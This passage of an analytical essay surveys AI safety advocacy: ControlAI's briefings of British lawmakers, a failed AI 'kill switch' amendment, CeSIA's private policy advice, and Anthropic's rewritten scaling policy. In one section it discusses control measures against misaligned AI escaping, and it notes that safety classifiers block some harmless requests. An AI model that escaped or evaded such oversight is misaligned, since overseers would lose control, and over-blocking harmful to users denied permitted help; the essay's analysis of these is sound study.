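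The fourth stage is a public statement in the lawmaker's own words, and the fifth is parliamentary action, such as a debate, an amendment or a bill. ControlAI credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In one of them, a peer urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The same peer spoke of a lifelong interest in the subject, so ControlAI may have prompted the peer to voice a concern they already had.

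### A friendly evaluation

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), lgonza (a username) and a co-author assessed the British campaign. They concluded that giving ControlAI more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. They disclose a conflict of interest, as both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft.

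The evaluators found that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026, about 16 months after the campaign began. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members gave the briefings. To judge whether this was a good result, the evaluators compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety.

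| Campaign and starting year | Supporters | Time | Staff working on politicians | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed the statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on leaving the EU |
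| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a motion for a climate law |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a caucus |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | Signed letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK, 1986 | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined parliamentary groups on development |
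| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge, 2025 | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown | Pledged to vote for the climate |

ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each person doing briefings. The evaluators rank its method as more efficient than the others, but the ranking depends on rough staff counts. Zero Hour recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, which is 22 per person if two people did the work. If only one person did, the rate would be 45, well above ControlAI's.

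Each of the other campaigns started with at least one big advantage, such as founders with friends in Parliament, an early celebrity supporter or a public that already agreed. ControlAI had none, and its subject was new to most politicians, which makes its result more impressive. When it began, the evaluators could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a public statement on extinction from AI, the US congressman Ted Lieu. The experts who told ControlAI that politicians would refuse to hear about extinction were wrong, at least about Britain.

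The evaluators also report that about 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. That figure covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet, and they were probably more open to the message than their colleagues. It also doesn't account for all the signatures. If each of roughly 160 meetings had been with one unconvinced lawmaker, that rate would have produced about 78 supporters. Many of the other signatories presumably signed by email or agreed before the meeting. The evaluators credit emails from constituents with only five to ten signatures.

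A signature is weak evidence of how much a lawmaker cares. After the campaign passed 100 supporters, a critic looked up five of the MPs on the list and found that one, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing on AI or only comments on topics like deepfakes and data centres. The critic also noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion on the dangers of chatbots that February, so a few dozen signatures on a worried statement about AI may not be hard to get. The evaluators count only 20 public statements on extinction risk from the briefings.

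Another reader of Alfour's essay argued that information may be enough to get a signature, but that lawmakers must believe in the danger before they pass a law that costs powerful companies a lot of money. If so, persuasion looks easy to ControlAI only because its first request is an easy one. Alfour replied that this objection is safe to make while the statements exist and the laws do not, and that he wants a series of public actions, each harder than the one before. The comparison campaigns cannot settle the dispute, because the evaluators picked well-known and fairly successful ones, which don't show whether failed campaigns also collected signatures quickly. The two that helped change the law or the constitution, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, had broad public support as well as signatures.

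### What became of the "kill switch"

The plan's first serious attempt to change the law was New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential computer systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with advice from ControlAI and tabled it in March 2026 with support from Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. Computer Weekly described it as an AI "kill switch".

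NC12 would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The full text appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise essential networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, for example to human life on a large scale. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. The government would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. These measures might have helped to contain an accident, but they would not have stopped anyone from training a superintelligence.

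The amendment never came to a vote. On 3 June, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) still showed "No decision". MPs debated it on 16 June alongside dozens of other proposed changes. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), they voted on only three, rejected all of them, and passed the bill without NC12.

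Lord Clement-Jones, a ControlAI supporter, revived the idea of an AI kill switch in the House of Lords in September, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government turned it down, with ministers arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or develop it, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

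That answer doesn't fit Alfour's theory well. ControlAI had already briefed the prime minister's office, so a lack of information doesn't explain the refusal well. Ministers gave a version of the race argument. ControlAI has responded by briefing lawmakers in other countries too. A single employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, which led to parliamentary hearings, and a small American team has met 18 members of Congress.

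Ministers also hear far more from companies than from campaigners. The evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined. ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, who can sign statements and ask questions but rarely decide government policy.

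Sobel also introduced a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined but was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). American lawmakers have also proposed a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

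In October the government proposed its own additions to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October would help the government find out how security incidents involving AI happen and stop them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. ControlAI's supporters had kept the subject before Parliament for months, but the timing is weak evidence that their campaign produced the clause, because AI systems had also carried out real cyberattacks by then, which gave ministers a strong reason of their own to act. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that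 Lake was about to take the subject to the Commons.

### Extinction as an opening message

Lawmakers may sign after hearing about extinction, but such warnings do little to move the wider public. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100 on the study's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed an actual petition for AI regulation, so the trial included some real behaviour.

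Events outside the laboratory fit this result. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition that stopped a data centre. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition is much easier than marching. But a data centre is also planned for a specific site, where a local board can refuse it permission, whereas someone who fears extinction has no obvious place to object.

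Some advocates want to start with the harms people already feel. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries most about extinction, told Transformer that the movement has to "take side roads to get to the destination" by appealing to parents, workers and people who live near data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that an alliance with these groups would drop extinction risk as soon as it had to choose what to put in a bill. He thinks AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could lose both.

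Britain's Online Safety Act gives some support to Sherman's approach, because it shows that a law passed partly in response to a concrete harm can later be extended. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online. Her father's campaign, and a coroner's finding that the material had contributed to her death, helped to build support for a law that covers far more than self-harm. Ministers can add new offences to it, and the government has since moved to bring AI chatbots within it. But every extension so far has dealt with harm to people using a product, and rules on what a company may train before it has any users would be a much bigger step.

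Leading with a smaller harm can also look dishonest. ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes before it adopted the Direct Institutional Plan. A critic later accused the group of exaggerating the deepfake problem to slow AI down for other reasons, which Alfour denied. Advocates who say openly that they fear extinction avoid that suspicion.

The trial is weaker evidence about briefings than about public campaigns. In a private meeting, lawmakers can question the person making the claim, and their job includes thinking about unlikely disasters. ControlAI could reasonably talk to lawmakers about extinction while other groups talk to the public about children and jobs. But it will eventually need public support if lawmakers are to vote for something their own government opposes.

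### Why worried voters may not vote on AI

Polls show broad support for regulation. In a Gallup poll of October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In Britain, 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse overall view of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

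Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. Seismic also found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while public warnings increased. Differences between surveys may explain part of such a large drop, but it doesn't support the expectation that warnings would spread concern on their own.

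Public concern about AI also may not affect elections. People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, but when they vote, they have to choose between candidates who also differ on prices, immigration and health care. A politician can safely ignore an opinion that most people hold if few of them would change their vote over it. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported expanding background checks to more gun sales, but the Senate blocked the expansion. Fewer people opposed it, but more of them voted on that issue alone.

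The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied nearly 1,800 US policy questions and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy once they accounted for what the wealthy and organised interest groups wanted. Other researchers have disputed how much this matters, since middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same thing. Still, the finding suggests that advocates should ask pollsters what would change people's votes, as well as what worries people.

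### Distraction and backlash

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

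These experiments are good evidence that worrying about one risk does not make readers worry less about another. They are weaker evidence about parliaments, newspapers and charitable funders, which have limited time and money. For example, a committee that devotes its only AI hearing to extinction has no hearing left for hiring algorithms.

Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when public worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. In his account, they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash "inevitable", and by 2025 politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities instead of its risks. He recommends a sober tone and limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger.

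The timing fits Amodei's account. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. At its successor in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. But between the two summits the US government had changed, competition with China had grown, and investors had put vast sums into AI. These changes would have pushed politicians away from safety even if advocates had spoken more carefully. Amodei does not separate their effects from those of the advocates' warnings. As the head of a frontier developer, he has an interest in limited rules, although he has asked for more regulation than most of his rivals have.

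ControlAI's experience suggests that plain warnings don't have to divide lawmakers by party. The letter to Burnham had signatories from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. This does not refute Amodei's complaint, which was mostly about sensational social media accounts. A calm private briefing can be blunt without being sensational. American politics is also more polarised than Britain's, so the British experience may not carry over.

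Frightening language could also push a few people towards violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, had earlier parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted his choice of words. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have issued dire warnings for decades without many attacks on oil executives, and suggests that a movement that gives angry people something useful to do may prevent more violence than silence would.

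### Whether warnings sped up the race

The most troubling objection is that early warnings helped to create the companies that advocates now want to restrain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*, brought the risk of extinction to a wide audience and was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if Google did not get there first. They founded OpenAI together that year. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with having "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by interesting many people in the subject and helping DeepMind to find funding. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

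The founders' words are good evidence of what motivated them, though Altman may have been teasing a critic. The warnings' effect on the pace of AI is much less certain. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and chips were improving anyway. Without the warnings, some other company would probably have built large language models, perhaps a few years later, and that delay could matter a great deal to people who think alignment research is running out of time.

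Staying silent would achieve less today, because every large technology company already knows that powerful AI is valuable. The danger now is that governments will react as the founders did. A minister who hears that superintelligence will decide the balance of power may want to build it before China does, and calling it a national security threat could encourage this. Advocates can reduce the risk by explaining why a country could not control a superintelligence it built, instead of dwelling on its power.

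### Whether researchers inside companies should speak out

Warnings about AI would be more convincing if they came from the people who build it. Soares and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, have argued online about how openly such people should speak. Soares wants safety researchers to say in interviews, even in passing, that the race is insane and that it would be better if everyone stopped, including their own employer. He reports that elected officials have noticed that AI companies don't say this, and take it as a sign that the companies aren't really worried. He thinks that even a dozen respected people speaking up at one company could make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually the company's leaders, to do the same.

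Nanda doubts that warnings from a few employees would make much difference when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has already given similar ones. He would have been surprised if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, were willing to make such a statement. A researcher who embarrassed the company would probably lose permission to give interviews, and senior managers might come to see safety staff in general as troublemakers. Nanda thinks his influence on technical decisions inside DeepMind does more good than his media appearances, and he would rather people made the case in internal memos and company chat channels. He concedes that people who hear him interviewed may wrongly assume he is telling them everything he thinks.

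Soares considers that drawback close to decisive, because companies point to their safety researchers to justify continuing, and a researcher who has to hide an opinion about the AI race may be contributing to safetywashing. He thinks anyone whose employer forbids even a passing remark about the race should consider resigning and publicly explaining why. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety, and the press widely covered his criticisms. Nanda counters Soares's argument by saying that a large company's press office has little to do with the people who decide how to train a model, so a researcher can infer little from a strict media policy about whether those people will listen.

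A former OpenAI researcher in the discussion once agreed with Nanda but later changed his mind. He recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there, even when he hardly cared whether he kept the job. He now thinks most people in such organisations copy each other's caution, so a few who speak honestly can change what everyone else feels able to say.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement gives both men some support. Far more employees signed it than Nanda's 50, and their numbers kept any one of them from standing out. But its request was much milder than asking the government to shut down their employers.

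## Giving institutions advice and measures they can readily accept

Nanda thinks he does more good through technical decisions inside DeepMind than through interviews, and some advocates who deal with governments have reached a similar conclusion. They expect officials and managers to do more about AI risk if someone makes it easy. A ministry may have only a handful of people working on AI, with a summit to prepare and a speech to write. An advocate who helps them can get a paragraph on catastrophic risk into a document the ministry was going to publish anyway, without the ministry having to change its priorities. Other governments can later copy the paragraph.

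In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2026) describes this work from experience. He runs the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris and moved from technical research into policy about two years before writing the essay. He says 70% of CeSIA's work is private, mostly memos and letters meant for a single policymaker.

### Three ways to conduct a meeting

Segerie started out using an approach he calls the bazooka, in which the advocate delivers a prepared briefing without spending much time on what the official needs. This makes sense if there will never be a second meeting. It also does little harm in a parliament, where an annoyed member is one of hundreds. But in a government's executive branch, he says, perhaps three or four people matter for AI and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can hurt the advocate's standing with all of them.

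He now prefers to begin as a "useful assistant", finding out what the official is working on that month and helping with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. He might write a short note on a question that puzzles the official, or introduce them to someone worth knowing. Often the most useful help is political cover, because an official can back a measure more safely if another government document already uses the same wording. CeSIA also commissioned a poll in which French supporters of "red lines", or absolute limits on AI, outnumbered opponents by nine to one across party lines, and it uses the result to reassure nervous advisers.

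Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the advocate's real concern. The advocate is by then a trusted adviser and can speak more frankly. Segerie thinks the advocate has to do so eventually, because an adviser who never explains the danger risks becoming a sycophant.

A senator's account of how he uses advice offers some support for this approach. He was one of 12 decision-makers in North America and Europe who answered a questionnaire for *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025). He said the job covers too many subjects to manage without help from interest groups. He checks their claims himself and asks them who disagrees with them and why. If he later finds a major objection that a group left out, he tells the group he will discount its view. This is one politician's description of his own habits, but it suggests that advisers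 can safely bring up awkward facts, and may lose influence if they don't.

### A few officials or a whole parliament

Segerie thinks ControlAI's briefings of large numbers of lawmakers make sense in Britain, where the prime minister comes from Parliament and backbenchers can sometimes force the government to act. He is less sure they would work in France, where the constitution gives the president unusual power and the European Union has already passed the main AI law, leaving less for the French parliament to decide. The president's office sets the country's long-term direction, including what an international summit will be about. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute works on and whether France supports proposed changes to the EU's AI Act. Segerie would rather brief the two or three officials who matter than try to persuade the whole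 parliament. If CeSIA had three times the staff, he would assign about a third of them to briefing lawmakers.

His argument is even stronger for international work, because diplomats and ministries negotiate at the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and there is no world parliament to lobby. Even after a legislature passes a law, officials decide whether to enforce it. The AI Act also leaves out military systems and models that a company uses only internally, so for now only executive decisions can deal with those.

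Officials can also act quickly when something frightens them, and they tend to turn to people they already know. Segerie thinks Anthropic's Mythos model did more to alert policymakers in 2026 than any open letter had, although it mainly made them worry about cyberattacks, not yet about biological weapons or losing control of AI. An adviser with a draft measure ready can use such a moment.

Access to the right people does not guarantee success, however, and the British government rejected a ban even after ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office. Segerie says he has no experience of American politics, and he points out that a single state legislator, Scott Wiener, did a great deal to get SB 53 passed.

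### What CeSIA reports adding

CeSIA's most concrete results are changes to documents. A working group at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was drafting a report on red lines for AI. The draft covered how people might use AI harmfully but not how AI systems themselves might behave, and it hardly mentioned catastrophe or loss of control. CeSIA wrote a section on AI behaviour, and Segerie says the group included it.

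He also reports two additions to the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Participating companies answer standard questions about how they manage risk. CeSIA helped add a question about protecting whistleblowers. Its other addition asks about thresholds, meaning the point at which a severe risk from a model would be unreasonable unless the developer reduced it. A company can answer this more specifically than the opening question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which asks how it defines or classifies risks.

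The OECD publishes the answers in full but doesn't check whether they are true. According to *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm only that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They can remove an organisation from the published list if they learn that it gave false information.

Taking part is voluntary too. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. When the OECD (2026) launched a second version in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. They ranged from OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral to a preparatory school, but did not include Anthropic or Google. The new questions could still help a whistleblower or journalist compare a company's published answer with what it does, but Segerie gives no example of a developer changing its practice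 because of them.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

A reader who works in French AI policy objected that private advocacy has no mechanism for correcting mistakes. When a public campaign goes wrong, people criticise it. If a poor memo irritates one of the few officials who matter, other groups may also lose access without ever learning why. Segerie replied that his patient approach is meant to avoid such blunders, and that CeSIA takes advice from people with political experience. He also tries to claim credit only for results that others can check, such as the UNESCO text. This is better at preventing exaggerated claims of success than at revealing hidden failures, since a published document can't show what a clumsy meeting prevented. Funders could learn more by asking officials, in confidence, which groups they find useful.

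The same reader thought that trusted advisers have a reason to avoid unwelcome truths, because they could lose their positions by raising a disturbing new subject. Alfour of ControlAI has made a related criticism of how Segerie measures CeSIA's success, which is by counting how often official documents adopt its recommendations. Alfour argues that officials adopt language they already find comfortable, so a high count may show that CeSIA is following opinion instead of changing it. Segerie takes the point seriously. The UNESCO report is a partial counterexample, because its drafters had left out the subject that CeSIA added.

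Advisers can also bring officials to hear a blunt warning from someone else, and stay on good terms with them whatever the officials think of the speaker. A group called AI Safety Connect holds events alongside international AI summits, where officials have heard the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue that catastrophe is almost certain. Segerie says some of them were shaken.

### When the government changes

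Executive decisions are also easy to reverse. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including who held it and how it had performed in safety tests. Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Segerie accepts that access to officials depends on who is in government and can disappear after an election. He adds that if the United States refuses to cooperate until 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait.

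Some of the work survives a change of government, though. Biden's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses more on competitiveness but still tests models. California and New York have put transparency requirements into state law, which a president cannot revoke by executive order. Advisers can therefore protect their gains by helping officials write rules that a legislature can later adopt, or by working with several governments at once. Segerie acknowledges that legislation and public campaigns are slower but more likely to survive a hostile administration.

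### Ten employees with little influence

Like outside advisers, employees of an AI company can be ignored or dismissed by its managers. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be misaligned. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a developer that is rushing and doesn't take misalignment seriously, though about ten of its employees do. The company lets staff start projects without much permission. But the ten have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

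He contrasts this company with one cautious enough to want less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping during their first year in use. He thinks competition makes such caution unlikely, so safety researchers should spend more time preparing for careless developers.

The ten employees' measures have to run on little computing power, because the ten control very little of the company's total (Shlegeris suggests 3%). The measures also have to be easy for everyone else to follow. If a safety check slows down another team's work, that team will have it removed. The ten should therefore keep anything complicated within their own team and ask very little of their colleagues. They could monitor the company's own use of AI, gather evidence of dangerous behaviour to show to managers, or study how to make later models more trustworthy.

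Far more people who worry about misalignment would be outside this company than inside it, and they could do much of the work in advance by developing methods for the ten people inside to adopt. If the careless company has a clear lead, Shlegeris thinks more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader can use over reducing the risks from their own less capable models.

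Several readers thought he was too optimistic. Ten people are 1% of a staff of a thousand researchers, but one reader guessed that they would get only 0.3% of the computing power because the company would value other work more. Another recalled that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on superintelligence and then failed to deliver it. Greenblatt, who helped develop the scenario, defended a figure above 1%, arguing that some safety work has other uses that the ten could point to.

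One reader raised the more serious objection that almost every useful measure interferes with other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. The reader accepted that the ten might be able to review records of the company's AI use after the fact, especially if the review also produced information the company wanted. Others warned that managers might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move the most important work to a small, secret group.

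Shlegeris usually advises worried employees not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, although it depends on their skills. Soares wants people to consider resigning if their employer won't let them speak. The two could agree that someone whose managers block every useful measure should consider leaving. Nobody has tested how much ten safety staff could achieve at such a company, and Shlegeris has since changed his emphasis. The scenario still sets a useful minimum, because a measure that would survive even there should be easy for a better company to adopt.

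### Scaling policies in place of a pause

The best-known offer to AI companies is the scaling policy, which dates from 2023. That year, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for an immediate pause, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was working with METR on a proposal that developers might accept. He would have preferred the whole world to pause, but saw scaling policies as a compromise with people who disagreed. Under such a policy, a developer keeps building more capable models, but names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people to produce biological weapons, and the safeguards it will need by then. A company can sign up without slowing down at all, and has to pause only if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready.

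Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says his main goals were to give companies a deadline for building safeguards that they would be embarrassed to miss, and to try out practices that governments could later require. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

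Anthropic also hoped the policy would start the kind of "race to the top" that Amodei describes. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that the same principles helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks.

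It is hard to say how many of the 11 were following Anthropic's example. Governments were also pressing companies to publish frameworks, and many companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Segerie credits the Seoul agreement for most of the frameworks. DeepMind's came out only days before the summit. Companies that imitate a framework can also produce a weaker version. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), DeepMind says only that it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments, where this would help, if one of its models posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety.

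### Promises kept, weakened and replaced

Anthropic's policy led to better safeguards. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protection against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without it. Many departments had to cooperate, and each had other priorities. He is less sure that the result justified the effort.

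Anthropic admitted to small lapses in 2024. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. A more important change came in May 2025, the month the stronger protections took effect, when the company narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model, according to Anthropic's policy history (2026).

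In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The table shows what happened to the policy's main commitments, based on Williams and Freund's analysis.

| Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which implied pausing if necessary | Dropped, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause |
| Protection against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | Kept, whatever rivals do |
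| Future security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A written case that it had controlled the danger of misalignment, once AI could do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" at a later threshold |
| No regular report on the overall risk from its models | A public risk report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

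The old policy always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. When Anthropic published that version in October 2024, it still advertised its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, whereas under the old policy it started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if rivals had none.

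Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives two main reasons for dropping the implied pause. One is the familiar argument about rivals, and the other is that the thresholds never produced the clear warning he had expected. By 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models added little risk of biological attack, but even after an expensive trial it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused then might seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to decide that a model fell short of any threshold that would be burdensome to cross.

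Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the rewrite at first but came to think that an honest, weaker policy is better than a strict one the company won't follow. They still worry that other developers will treat it as permission to weaken their own policies. They also say that a company that blames competition should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In October 2026 it promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei has also proposed binding legislation.

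Others, including the blogger Zvi, saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks how far Anthropic benefited from people relying on commitments that it later abandoned. Some of those people may have taken jobs there or defended the company in public. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself, but he thinks people should judge the changes on their merits.

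The change soon mattered. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, and said its newest released model probably fell short. Karnofsky had expected the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at a similar threshold. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could have used the old policy's escape clause instead, but it had promised that if it did, it would put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The policy as rewritten in February 2026 required it only to pursue the relevant safety goals on its own list.

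Anthropic has kept the new promises so far. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and in October it finished one of its safety goals, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its classifiers, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company could readily accept both measures. The scaling policy got safeguards into use when they placed a small or moderate burden on the company, but it failed when the next safeguards might have required a pause.

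### Whether helpers become part of the problem

Critics say that companies gain respectability from this sort of cooperation whether or not it makes anyone safer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safetywashing at AI companies, whose leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present their own safety research as a reason to let them build it before someone worse does. Ten sincere employees could help a careless company make that argument, even if the company ignored most of their proposals.

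Anthropic's classifiers are evidence against the strongest version of this charge. They block some harmless requests, annoy paying customers and take up engineers' time that could go to improving the product. A company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a measure with fewer drawbacks. But safeguards that are useful against misuse of current models can still make people too confident about future models, so outsiders need to ask which dangers a measure covers as well as whether it works.

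Companies can also influence what their safety researchers say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers began to avoid projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said that optimistic claims about AI got through review much more easily than warnings did.

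Organisations outside the companies are less independent than they may look. METR's founder and several of its researchers previously worked at frontier developers. Much of the field relies on a few donors, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. People in this world often live near each other and share friends, which makes cooperation easy and public criticism awkward.

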